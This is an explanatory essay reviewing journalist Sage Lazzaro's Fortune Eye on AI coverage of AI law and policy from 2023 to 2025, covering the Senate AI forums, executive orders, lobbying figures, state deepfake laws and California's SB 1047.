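# Sage Lazzaro's coverage of AI regulation in Fortune's Eye on AI newsletter

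## Who is Sage Lazzaro, and what did she write about AI law for Fortune?

Sage Lazzaro is a technology journalist in New York City who wrote issues of Eye on AI, Fortune magazine's newsletter on artificial intelligence, from August 2023 to April 2025. Several journalists take turns writing the newsletter, and most of its readers want to know what AI means for companies. Most of Lazzaro's issues were about products, start-ups and AI at work. About one in five dealt with law and government: closed meetings in the US Senate, President Biden's executive order on AI, bills in Connecticut and California, the European Union's AI Act, and the technology industry's warnings that regulation would "stifle innovation".

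Lazzaro started eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when lawmakers in Washington, Brussels and several US state capitals were trying to write rules for generative AI. Some of their drafts never became law, and one of the most important measures of the period lasted less than fifteen months.

### Career

In *Welcome to Sage Loves Tech* (2025), the opening post of her own newsletter, Lazzaro says she has worked in technology journalism for twelve years and first wrote about AI in 2014, when the field was still "a niche research pursuit". Before Fortune she was a senior tech editor at Business Insider, according to Fortune's author page, *Sage Lazzaro*, and she has also written for VentureBeat, Wired, OneZero, Supercluster, Vice and The New York Observer. A contributor profile, also titled *Sage Lazzaro*, adds that she studied at Rutgers University and held senior posts at VentureBeat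 and the Observer. In 2020 she launched a newsletter for Everytown for Gun Safety, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws.

Lazzaro covers the effect of technology on society, and she came to AI law from there. Her newsletter's front page lists tech ethics, cybersecurity and digital culture alongside AI. In the launch post, she says she wants readers to ask "who gets to decide, and who gets to benefit from AI", and adds that "Nothing about AI is inevitable." She wrote that seven months after leaving Eye on AI, so it is a description in hindsight, but the same interest appears in her headlines from the start. One from September 2023 is about the US government limiting who takes part in its conversations on AI.

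At Fortune her byline read "Contributing writer", a label that magazines usually give to a regular outside contributor. Her colleague Jeremy Kahn wrote the newsletter pieces Fortune ran in late July 2023. Lazzaro's earliest Fortune article followed on 1 August, about a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car five years before and what it exposed about AI in the workplace. For the rest of that year she usually appeared on Tuesdays, with an occasional extra issue on a Friday. On 4 January 2024 she moved to Thursdays, and Kahn's issues came out on Tuesdays. (Fortune calls the newsletter "biweekly", meaning twice a week.)

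Her last issue went out on 3 April 2025. At the end of its opening article, *A new wildfire prediction AI model shows why data rules* (2025), she wrote that the issue would "sadly be my last" and that Kahn, Sharon Goldman and Fortune's technology team would carry on. In Fortune's Eye on AI listing for mid-April to early June 2025, Goldman's name is on every Thursday issue and there are no issues by Lazzaro.

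She still wrote for Fortune from June 2025 to June 2026 about how businesses use AI, with articles on Visa and Honeywell and later on Bank of America and Pinterest. None of those headlines concerns AI legislation. The closest to a safety story is a November 2025 article about the creator of an AI therapy app who shut it down because he decided it was too dangerous. She also writes for LeadDev, a publication for software engineering managers, and for the website of Mercury, a financial technology company. She started her own newsletter, Sage Loves Tech, on 6 November 2025 and had published seven issues by the end of March 2026, including one on the document in which the AI company Anthropic sets out the values it intends for its model Claude.

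### How an issue of Eye on AI is built

The issue of 2 May 2024 is typical of the newsletter's format. Lazzaro opened with a signed essay, *You'll probably need to learn a new acronym* (2024), about the Rabbit R1, a $200 handheld AI device, and "large action models", which carry out tasks such as ordering a meal, whereas a chatbot would only produce text. Four one-paragraph news briefs followed her signature, one each with material from CNBC, Business Insider, The Verge and TechCrunch. Next was a research item, with credit to the news site Semafor, on a proposal by Amazon researchers for removing unwanted data from a trained model. The issue closed with links to other Fortune writers' articles, a calendar of conferences, and a number of the week, the $32 billion that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent on AI infrastructure in the first quarter of 2024.

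Lazzaro gives her own views in the lead essay, where she has room to report on a subject and argue about it. For the wildfire essay, she got comments from two researchers at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and used their results to support her broader claim that good data is critical if AI is to produce scientific breakthroughs.

A news brief is much weaker evidence of Lazzaro's own views. It usually condenses another outlet's story, so including it shows that the story seemed worth a paragraph that week. It does not show that Lazzaro agreed with anyone in it, such as a lobbyist warning about a state bill.

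The division isn't strict, though. One brief from 2 May 2024 covered an old email exchange in which Microsoft executives worried about falling behind Google in AI, and Lazzaro ended it with her own opinion that tech giants use their "deep pockets" to team up with start-ups and stay competitive. Briefs sometimes contain original reporting too. One in her last issue includes a quotation that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, gave to Fortune. Many lead essays, meanwhile, are mainly explanation. The Rabbit essay, for example, makes a few dry comments about the device but has no contentious thesis.

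Headlines are the least reliable guide to a writer's views, since at most publications an editor writes them or has the final say. "Connecticut swings big on AI regulation—and strikes out" doesn't show whether the writer was sorry or relieved.

### The kinds of rule she was covering

Her policy issues move between measures that differ greatly in legal force, often within a single week's news.

A statute is the strongest form of AI regulation. It binds companies and individuals directly, and courts enforce it until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. The EU AI Act has this force. As an EU regulation, it applies in every member state without national parliaments having to pass their own versions, although its duties start in stages over several years. The US Congress passed no comparable general law on AI in the period Lazzaro covered.

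In place of such a law, the United States had an executive order, which is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can tell them to write guidance, hire experts or change how they buy software, but it can place duties on private companies only where a statute already gives the government that power. Biden's October 2023 order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require reports from developers of the most powerful models. The next president can easily cancel an executive order, as happened to this one.

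A state bill has no force until both chambers of the legislature pass it (Nebraska has only one) and the governor signs it or lets it become law unsigned. Most bills fail, but those that become law can affect companies outside the state, because a company that wants customers in California has to follow California law wherever its offices are. Congress can override state laws by passing a federal one, which is why AI companies that dislike state bills often say they would prefer a single national standard.

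In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their models for safety before release and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. No law set a penalty for breaking them. A regulator could perhaps have treated a broken public promise as deception of consumers, but that would have been much weaker than a rule backed by inspectors and fines. Kahn's headline in Fortune that month was that there might be "less to Meta's White House A.I. pledge than meets the eye".

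These are the main legal events of Lazzaro's time at the newsletter, plus the pledge that came just before it:

- 21 July 2023: seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- 13 September 2023: the US Senate holds the first of its AI Insight Forums, closed meetings between senators, executives and experts.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs his executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI (the 2023 AI order).
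- 13 March 2024: the European Parliament passes the EU AI Act, which enters into force that August.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a California bill to impose safety duties on developers of the largest AI models.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes the 2023 AI order on his first day back in office.

### Her pieces on AI law and policy

Fortune's author pages list about 90 articles by Lazzaro from her time at Eye on AI. Four, from mid-December 2023, appear to be conference reports, and the rest are newsletter issues. The table shows the eighteen whose headlines concern law, regulation or government policy on AI. Titles and dates follow Fortune's listings from autumn 2023 to early 2025. Three dots mark a cut in a long title.

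| Date | Title |
|---|---|
| 12 Sept 2023 | The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I. … |
| 19 Sept 2023 | The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to 'stifle innovation' |
| 29 Sept 2023 | Will U.S. states figure out how to regulate AI before the feds? |
| 17 Oct 2023 | The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington |
| 31 Oct 2023 | The 'World Cup' of AI policy kicks off |
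| 28 Nov 2023 | AI was at the top of the agenda at the African Union's summit |
| 22 Dec 2023 | 2023's most pleasant surprise: U.S. Senators and AI experts' productive discussions |
| 4 Jan 2024 | Attention AI experts: The White House wants you |
| 11 Jan 2024 | Lawmakers declare war on deepfakes … |
| 14 March 2024 | The EU AI Act passed. Now the real work begins |
| 28 March 2024 | Good luck keeping up with the whirlwind of new AI regulation |
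| 9 May 2024 | Connecticut swings big on AI regulation—and strikes out |
| 16 May 2024 | Senate AI group punts on regulation … |
| 6 June 2024 | A UN Report on AI and human rights … |
| 8 Aug 2024 | Judges, courts, and lawyers … Now the UN wants to rein it in |
| 12 Sept 2024 | Australian lawmakers force Meta to admit only regulation will force … |
| 19 Sept 2024 | California Governor's desk overflows with AI bills … |
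| 23 Jan 2025 | Race to build more AI infrastructure … and the U.S. presidential transition |

Eighteen out of about 90 is about a fifth. A looser count would add seven more and bring the share to a little over a quarter. Those seven cover a transparency scorecard for AI developers, police use of AI (twice), watermarks for AI-generated images, Anthropic's call for standard safety testing, OpenAI's sales pitch to the US military, and new guidelines on bias in medical algorithms. Both counts are based on headlines, so they exclude any policy news in the briefs of the other issues.

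The bylines need checking because Lazzaro's colleagues also wrote about AI regulation. In the spring of 2024, Goldman asked in one issue whether Big Tech should get to decide if its own technology is safe, and four weeks later Kahn used Elon Musk's latest fundraising to argue for getting "serious about AI regulation". Either piece could be mistaken for Lazzaro's. Her own issues can also be hard to identify, because Fortune filed several from 2023 under Leadership, Tech or AI instead of Newsletters. One of these was the "stifle innovation" essay, which can be recognised as part of Eye on AI only from the label and greeting on the article itself.

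Lazzaro often covered policy news quickly. Her issue on the "World Cup" of AI policy came out the day after Biden signed his order, and her issue on the EU AI Act came out the day after the European Parliament voted on it. Her policy pieces became less frequent over time. From 12 September 2023 to 11 January 2024, nine of her 20 issues had a headline about law or government. Over the next eight months, eight of about 35 did. Of the 26 issues after the California piece of 19 September 2024, only one, on the presidential transition, is in the table.

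Part of the reason may be that the Senate's forums were over and AI companies were releasing products rapidly, which a business newsletter would be expected to follow. This left an awkward gap in her headlines. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 ten days after her article about the bills on his desk, but her next lead headline, on 3 October, was about start-ups giving up on building large language models. If she wrote about the veto that autumn, it was under a headline about something else.

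## How does she answer the claim that regulation stifles innovation?

Lazzaro answers this claim most directly in her essay of 19 September 2023 on tech warnings not to "stifle innovation". She replies that the people giving the warning have money at stake and that AI is already hurting people. Both points are true, but neither quite addresses whether rules would slow innovation.

### Raised hands, then warnings

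The essay starts with the first AI Insight Forum, held six days earlier, where Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked whether the government needed to regulate AI. All the executives present raised their hands. Lazzaro writes that industry leaders have since issued a "chorus" of warnings that rules would hold back innovation and weaken the US position against China. She concludes that the industry "would really prefer to continue running free".

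Her first example is a blog post by the investor Elad Gil, who argued that regulating AI now would only send it overseas. Muddu Sudhakar, chief executive of the AI company Aisera, emailed her that "heavy handed regulations" would "choke our country's budding leadership". In a talk called "2,851 Miles", Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, had credited Silicon Valley's success to its distance from Washington. He got a standing ovation, and the investors who joined him on stage joked about officials reviewing software code.

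Lazzaro then cites two Republican senators. Ted Cruz of Texas warned that holding back innovation could let "adversaries like China" overtake the United States. Roger Marshall of Kansas told Wired that the United States was leading and would be "just fine" if it stayed in front.

The contrast between the raised hands and the warnings is weaker than it looks. Schumer asked everyone in the room, including advocates and sceptics, only whether government should have a role in overseeing AI (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, Associated Press). Someone could say yes to that and still oppose nearly every bill. At the same meeting, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, spoke against the licences that other companies favoured.

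Cruz's warning comes from a written statement for a subcommittee hearing on AI transparency, which appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz* press release. Lazzaro's 12 September issue mentions that hearing as the previous day's news, so it came before the Forum and Cruz wasn't reacting to the Forum. In the essay she calls it just "the hearing", which most readers would take to mean the Forum.

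More importantly, Gil, Sudhakar and Gurley were not among the people who raised their hands. Two of them were attacking those people.

### An interest on both sides

Gurley's talk was mostly about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. In *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*, Mollman (2023) describes him getting the audience to shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" His example was Tropos Networks, a Benchmark-backed start-up. He said hundreds of mayors hoped to use its wireless technology for free city wi-fi, until Verizon and Comcast pushed bills through the Pennsylvania legislature to protect themselves from such competitors. Gurley then showed a headline about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urging the Senate to regulate AI. He accused the leading companies of disparaging open-source AI because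 it was "their biggest threat".

Lazzaro's essay includes almost none of this. She presents the talk as the "innovation-over-all argument" and gives the point about incumbents half a sentence, in connection with Gil, without answering it. Elsewhere she comes close to granting it when she notes that critics think Big Tech lobbies for regulation that barely affects its position and "perhaps even benefits" it.

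Both sides can be accused of self-interest. Someone who invests in AI start-ups gains if there are no rules, and a leading developer may gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Mollman quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" as competition for keeping the company's models closed. Lazzaro is right to tell readers that Benchmark presents itself as focused on AI start-ups, and they should want better evidence than Gurley's word. But neither his investments nor Altman's position can settle whether rules protect incumbents or make AI safer.

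Lazzaro's reporting on "open" models complicates Gurley's picture of who the incumbents are. Loosely, an open model is one that outsiders can download and run. In *The ugly truth about ‘open’ A.I. models* (2023), published four weeks before the innovation essay, she reported on *Open (For Business)*, a paper by Widder, Whittaker and West (2023). They found no agreed definition of "open" AI and thought the word often worked as marketing. They called Meta's claim that its LLaMA-2 model was open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest", partly because Meta wrote its own licence, which the Open Source Initiative, the keeper of the standard definition, doesn't recognise. They also argued that free programming frameworks from Meta and Google lead developers to build systems that fit those companies' platforms.

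The three researchers told Lazzaro that lobbying had prompted the paper. Google, Microsoft's GitHub and a software trade group were seeking an exemption for open AI from the EU AI Act, although open AI was usually said to disrupt such companies. If the researchers were right, Gurley had described only some of the incumbents. OpenAI kept its models closed and asked for rules, while Meta released its models and stood to gain from exemptions.

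Lazzaro returned to the subject on 5 December 2023 in *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate*. Meta and IBM had launched a group of around 50 organisations to promote open AI, and an IBM vice-president told her that the group had yet to decide what "open" meant. She suspected that Meta, having failed to meet the old ideals of open source, was "stepping forward to change the ideals", and asked whether the effort might benefit incumbents. But she allowed that members such as CERN, the Linux Foundation and more than a dozen academic institutions gave the group some balance. She treated mixed motives more fairly here than in the September essay, which gave the other side's reasoning much less space.

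### What would rules cost?

Gil's case in *AI Regulation* is longer and more qualified than Lazzaro's summary suggests. When he wrote it, ChatGPT had been available for about nine months, and he thought lawmakers were reacting to dangers that were still mostly theoretical. He also thought AI could bring medical advice and personal tuition to people who have neither, and that delay would deprive them of that help. He says that rules make it more expensive to enter a market, as clinical trials do for new drugs, and that regulators who hope to work in an industry later have reason to favor its big companies.

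He also makes exceptions, which Lazzaro leaves out. He supports export controls on advanced chip technology and a system for reporting AI incidents, confidentially if necessary, so that regulators can track harms and near misses. He wants regulation once AI poses an "actual existential risk", which he expects within decades.

Some of his evidence is poor. He says the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has approved no new reactor design since the 1970s, but it certified Westinghouse's AP1000 in 2006, and an AP1000 entered commercial operation in Georgia less than two months before his post. His claim that the United States gets a far smaller share of its power from nuclear than France does is better supported, though regulation is only one possible reason for the difference.

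Research on the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), supports him better than his own examples do. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the arrival of new ones fell by half. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers, such as those for advertising and analytics, by 15% just after the law took effect. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, though the overall effect had faded by the end of 2018.

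This is evidence that a rule can reduce innovation and help large companies, and Lazzaro's two replies don't help a reader answer it. But it doesn't show that every AI rule would do the same. The GDPR applies to almost any business that handles personal data, down to a single app developer. A rule that covers only the developers of the largest models, as SB 1047 would have, puts its direct costs on the incumbents. The figures also don't measure the value of the privacy people gained.

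How much regulation slows innovation therefore depends on the rule, and some rules may slow it very little. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments can avoid overregulating now while building the ability to regulate competently later, using measures that reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. They still have to show this rule by rule, but incident reporting looks like a good candidate, and Gil already accepts it. Lazzaro could have pointed out that if an investor who wants to "hold off" on regulation will accept mandatory reporting, the disagreement is about particular rules, and a general appeal to "innovation" does little to settle it.

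### Harm that is already happening

Lazzaro's second reply is stronger. She writes that AI has been "sowing real-world harms for years", and lists copyright, workers' rights, and discriminatory bias in policing and home loans. This contradicts Gil's claim that people were calling for regulation without tangible examples of frequent harm. It also makes waiting seem less neutral, since people are harmed during the delay.

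However, her list doesn't show which laws legislators should pass. A writer whose book was included in a training set and a family denied a mortgage by a scoring system need different remedies, and requiring a licence to build large models might help neither.

Lazzaro doesn't address Cruz and Gil's reply that existing law already covers much of this. In the same statement, Cruz named the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and said the government should enforce them as written. Six months later, the AI ethicist Ravit Dotan similarly told Lazzaro that enforcing existing laws was probably a faster way to protect the public than writing new ones. But Dotan and Cruz disagree about what counts as enforcement. Dotan cited the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI as an important example, while Cruz called it "a clear abuse of authority". Cruz's case is weaker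 than the innovation argument alone would suggest, because he relies on existing law to argue against new rules but objects when an agency tries to use it. Lazzaro didn't make this point, though she had the material for it in separate issues of the newsletter.

### Who gets heard in Washington

Much of her other early policy writing is about access. On the eve of the Forum, in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I* (2023), she objected to the guest list and to holding the event behind closed doors. The guests included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of Google and Nvidia, along with what she called "a few ethics researchers". She wrote that many of the executives had a history of welcoming regulation in public while "deploying armies of lobbyists" against it. She quoted Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a co-author of the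 paper on open AI, who said the Senate had assembled a room for staff who wanted pictures with celebrities.

The meeting was a little more mixed than this implied. Civil rights and labour groups took part, and each participant got three minutes to speak, according to Jalonick and O'Brien. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher on algorithmic bias and the only academic there, said the organisers had taken "a lot of care" over balance. But Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, another co-author of the open AI paper, put the room's combined wealth at $550 billion. Members of both parties objected to the secrecy. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, stayed away and asked why Congress would invite "all the biggest monopolists in the world" and shut out the public.

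*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (17 October 2023) is less careful. It retells a Politico investigation of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation with billionaire backers and ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Schumer's three chief allies on AI legislation each had a fellow, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows the practice.

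Lazzaro argues persuasively that the public should know who pays congressional staff. She then treats the story as one about Big Tech, ending on the need to understand "the commercial motives shaping our regulations", but that description fits badly because Open Philanthropy gives money away and doesn't sell AI. Blumenthal, who had a fellow from OpenAI, was sponsoring a bill with Hawley that would have restricted the industry by letting a government body audit high-risk AI systems before licensing them. Gurley might reply, possibly correctly, that incumbents would want licences, but Lazzaro doesn't make that argument. Gil took his incident-reporting proposal from Open Philanthropy, so its ideas also appealed to people outside the companies it had ties to.

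### The 185% figure

In *Good luck keeping up with the whirlwind of new AI regulation* (28 March 2024), Lazzaro wrote that "the money spent on AI lobbying spiked 185% last year" and credited CNBC. The percentage is correct, but it doesn't measure spending.

The figure comes from OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks money in politics and analysed federal lobbying disclosures for CNBC. The number of organisations lobbying on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023, as Henshall (2024) also reported in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* That is an increase of 185%. The syndicated headline, *AI lobbying spikes nearly 200% as calls for regulation surge* (2024), leaves out what rose, so the slip is easy to understand.

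Nobody knows how much of the money went on AI. OpenSecrets searches the quarterly disclosure forms for "AI" or "artificial intelligence", according to *AI Lobby Expands*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. An organisation that raised AI once among twenty other subjects therefore counts the same as one that lobbied only on AI. The 2023 group spent $957 million on federal lobbying, but that covers every issue they lobbied on, according to Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*. The nearly $69 million that five large technology companies spent on lobbying in 2022, which Lazzaro reported in October 2023, also covers every issue.

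The correction barely weakens her broader point. Public Citizen counted more than 3,400 lobbyists working on AI issues in 2023, up 120% in a year, and corporations or their trade groups had hired 85% of them. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 81. More than 550 organisations lobbied on AI in the first half of 2024. Axios (2025) reported that technology companies' total spending on lobbying rose from $68 million in 2023 to $85.6 million in 2024, though that included lobbying on children's online safety, privacy and patents. Henshall also found that many companies took a cooperative line on regulation in public and a different one in private, as Lazzaro says executives do.

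### Which harms come first

Lazzaro prioritizes harms that are already evident. Besides the list in the innovation essay, her autumn 2023 issues cover the water that data centres consume, national stereotypes in AI-generated images and fake videos from the war in Israel and Gaza. Her later headlines are on similar subjects. In June 2024 she led one issue with a UN report on AI and human rights and another with three ethical problems that generative AI "most urgently needs to fix". She also devoted two issues to police use of AI.

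In her essays on influence and innovation, Lazzaro says very little about catastrophic risk, meaning the possibility that AI causes mass death or escapes human control. In the September essay she mentions it in a clause about Musk's warning to the Forum and in a quotation from Gil, who was arguing against regulation at the time. In October she relays the fear of Politico's sources that a focus on long-term risk would "divert Congress" from rules with more immediate effect. She includes no one arguing that the long-term risks might deserve their own rules. She did cover safety in 2024 issues on Anthropic's call for standard safety testing and on AI researchers who choose employers partly based on the employers' positions on safety.

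Her ranking was reasonable for 2023, when the evidence for biased software was much better than the evidence for catastrophe, but it later became harder to defend. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was limiting access to its Mythos model because hackers might use it to attack critical infrastructure, and the White House was preparing an order on testing such models before release.

### The same argument in May 2026

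President Trump postponed that order indefinitely on 21 May 2026, when executives were already travelling to the signing. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that it would have let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of the US lead over China.

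He had heard objections by phone from Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been his AI adviser until March. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would work as a licence in practice and that a later government could make it compulsory. Sacks also co-hosts All-In, the podcast at whose summit Gurley spoke in 2023.

Musk and Zuckerberg had both been in the room when Schumer asked for a show of hands, and Musk had come out saying that AI needed "a referee". This illustrates Lazzaro's suspicion well. But OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated support for the order, so the industry was again divided, and a reader could not have predicted each company's side just from knowing that AI companies have an interest in the rules.

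In August 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future. This network of political groups had more than $100 million to campaign against strict AI regulation in the 2026 midterms.

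## What did she report about US federal action and state bills, including SB 1047?

Lazzaro covered federal action mainly through President Biden's executive orders and the Senate's AI forums, and she surveyed state AI regulation in September 2023 and January 2024. She wrote very little about SB 1047, the most bitterly fought state AI bill of her time at the newsletter. She asked in a 2023 headline whether the states would work out how to regulate AI before Washington did, and they have.

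### Two executive orders

In August 2023 Biden restricted American investment in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum technology and some kinds of AI. Lazzaro explained in *Biden's executive order on China shows why A.I. is so different* (2023) that investors would have to tell the Treasury about some deals and could not make others. For AI, the proposed ban covered software using systems designed for military purposes, government intelligence or mass surveillance. Existing investments were exempt.

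She was most interested in how hard it is to define AI. She cited a Wall Street Journal report that the officials who drafted the order had struggled to separate commercial AI from military AI, and she saw "no easy answers". The Treasury later adopted a partial solution. Its final rules, in force since January 2025, are also based on how much computing power was used to train a model, so a deal can be prohibited whatever the developer says the model is for. Any such threshold is arbitrary, but investors can find out whether a model exceeds it.

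Lazzaro also included figures suggesting that US investors were already pulling back from China before the order. US private equity and venture capital investment there had dropped from $28.92 billion to $7.02 billion in 2022, the year before Biden signed it.

In *The 'World Cup' of AI policy kicks off* (2023), she reported that the 2023 AI order would require some AI companies to give the government their safety test results before releasing a model. Federal agencies would write standards and guidance on privacy, the government's own use of AI, and discrimination in housing and criminal justice. The order also commissioned a report on jobs, made it easier for skilled technology workers to immigrate, and called on Congress to pass a privacy law.

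All of that takes up one paragraph. She spends the rest of the essay on a voluntary code from the G7 countries, the AI safety summit that Britain was about to host, and the speed of AI progress. She stresses an "AI divide", in which rich countries dominate the discussion while workers in poorer ones do the low-paid labour behind the technology. She also doubts companies will keep voluntary promises. In the same issue, she cites research by Ravit Dotan and colleagues, who found no evidence such promises changed how companies manage risk.

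She doesn't mention the order's main weakness, which was that a later president could cancel it. *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) reports that agencies had finished most of the work Biden had assigned them by the time Trump did so. But the cancellation ended developers' duty to disclose information about their most powerful models, which was the part of the order that applied most directly to AI companies.

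### Was it the "first official action"?

Lazzaro wrongly called the October order "the U.S. government's first official action targeting the technology". Trump had launched the American AI Initiative by executive order in February 2019 to speed up government work on new AI tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *White House Seeks Industry Expertise to Advance AI Sector*. He signed another order in December 2020 on how federal agencies should use AI. A few weeks later the National AI Initiative Act, which coordinates federal research, became law as part of the annual defence bill.

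She could have caught the mistake from her own work, since she had written about the China order, which covered AI, eleven weeks earlier. The White House pledge that Kahn (2023) covered in the newsletter also came earlier.

Lazzaro would probably have been right to make a narrower claim, that the 2023 AI order was the first federal measure to make developers of the most powerful models report to the government. Earlier measures mostly promoted AI or dealt with the government's own use of it. Washington had spent several years encouraging AI before ChatGPT, but readers who took her wording literally would have thought it had ignored AI until then.

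### Hiring, forums and a change of president

In her 4 January issue, *Attention AI experts* (2024), Lazzaro reported that the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring rules, had let agencies hire AI computer engineers, AI computer scientists, IT specialists, and management and program analysts without rating and ranking the candidates or giving veterans the usual preference. A spokesman told her the reason was the urgency of Biden's order.

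She admits this is "in the weeds". She thinks the government has a "decent case" to make to people who could earn far more in industry, because many technology workers feel their companies have been reckless and put profits before people. She gives no evidence of how many would take the pay cut.

Two weeks earlier, she had looked back on the Senate's AI Insight Forums in *2023's most pleasant surprise* (2023). The nine sessions had 165 guests and covered subjects from elections and copyright to "doomsday scenarios". She praised the senators as "invested, prepared, and in agreement", and contrasted them with the members of Congress who had asked Mark Zuckerberg badly informed questions in 2018.

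That verdict rests on only three people. Two of them, Chuck Schumer and Todd Young, were among the four senators who ran the forums. The third, Mike Capps, was a guest at the seventh session, where he spoke about explainability, or how well people can understand why an AI system gave a particular answer. He told Lazzaro that the senators' questions were strong and that about 80 congressional staff were taking notes. Capps runs Howso, a company that sells explainable AI, so he had a reason to welcome the senators' interest in it. Lazzaro had readily pointed out such interests in September, but she doesn't here.

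She also relays his view that closing the sessions to the press kept senators from performing for the cameras. That's plausible, but Lazzaro had objected to the closed sessions in September, and she doesn't explain how outsiders could check what Capps told her.

Lazzaro wrongly writes that the first session's guests "consisted only of powerful tech executives". The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* notes that Raji attended, as did Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions. The error makes the forums' improvement look bigger than it was. Lazzaro's preview of the session had been more accurate.

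She also makes a more important error by calling the hosts "a U.S. Senate committee". Committees can amend bills and send them to the full Senate. The hosts were the Senate AI Working Group, an informal group that needed other people to turn its discussions into law. The group wrote in its May 2024 policy roadmap that it wanted to "complement" the work of committees. The roadmap contained recommendations but no bill, and Lazzaro's headline that week was that the group "punts on regulation".

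Her last lead headline on federal policy, *Race to build more AI infrastructure dominates tech* (2025), ran on 23 January 2025, in the week Trump returned to office. The piece opens with "AI infrastructure week (or decade)". OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX had just announced Stargate, a plan to build data centres across the United States.

### What the states were doing

In her survey *Will U.S. states figure out how to regulate AI before the feds?* (29 September 2023), Lazzaro found "a whole lot more" action in the states than in Washington, but much of it did not regulate AI companies. Oklahoma's governor, Kevin Stitt, had set up a task force on how the state's government could benefit from AI, and he hoped to use it to find "duplicate regulations". Governor Gavin Newsom of California had ordered state agencies to report on how generative AI might affect their work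 and the state's energy use and economy. Maine had banned the technology from government work for six months.

Nearly half the article is about a chatbot for the city of Amarillo, Texas. Richard Gagnon, the city's chief information officer, told Lazzaro that pupils at one middle school spoke 62 languages and dialects, so a tool that answered questions in many of them would help residents reach city services. She raised the risk of biased or invented answers and reported his safeguards, including a daily report to each department on people's questions and the chatbot's replies. This local reporting is useful, but it doesn't help answer the question in her headline.

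Lazzaro's best evidence came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a non-profit, which counted ten states that had put AI provisions into broader consumer privacy laws that passed or were due to take effect that year. Some of these let people opt out of certain automated decisions. By that measure, some states were already regulating AI before the Senate had finished its forums.

In *Lawmakers declare war on deepfakes* (January 2024), she reported that South Carolina legislators wanted to ban election deepfakes within 90 days of an election. These are AI-made or AI-altered videos, images or recordings that falsely show a candidate doing or saying something. Washington, Minnesota and Michigan had passed election deepfake laws in 2023, while seven other states had tried and failed. She named Texas, California and Virginia as the first states to pass such laws, in 2019, but Virginia's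 law was about sexual images.

Her doubts about these laws are sensible. A 90-day rule leaves anything older "fair game", and by the time someone is fined or jailed, millions of people may have seen the video. Meta required political advertisers to disclose their use of AI, but that didn't cover ordinary users' posts. She also didn't trust detection software, most of which had so far proved unreliable.

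In September 2024 Newsom signed three bills on election deepfakes and two protecting performers from digital copies of themselves. In *California Governor's desk overflows with AI bills* (2024), Lazzaro expected them to have "real impact", though she thought technology companies would probably challenge the one that made large platforms remove or label deceptive election content. She didn't discuss free speech. On 2 October, a month before the election, a federal judge blocked most of another of the laws, a ban on distributing deceptive election material. In August 2025 the same judge struck down the ban because it violated the First Amendment, and the platform law because it conflicted with a federal statute that shields websites from liability for users' posts.

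### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. Their developers would have had to test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build weapons of mass destruction or attack critical infrastructure, and report safety incidents. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that carried an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm". Fortune's main report on the bill is Sharon Goldman's *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, published on 15 July 2024.

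Wiener called it a "light touch" bill. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks said that most companies were already doing safety tests to comply with Biden's order, and that the bill would make the tests a legal requirement that a future president couldn't rescind. Trump rescinded Biden's order six months later.

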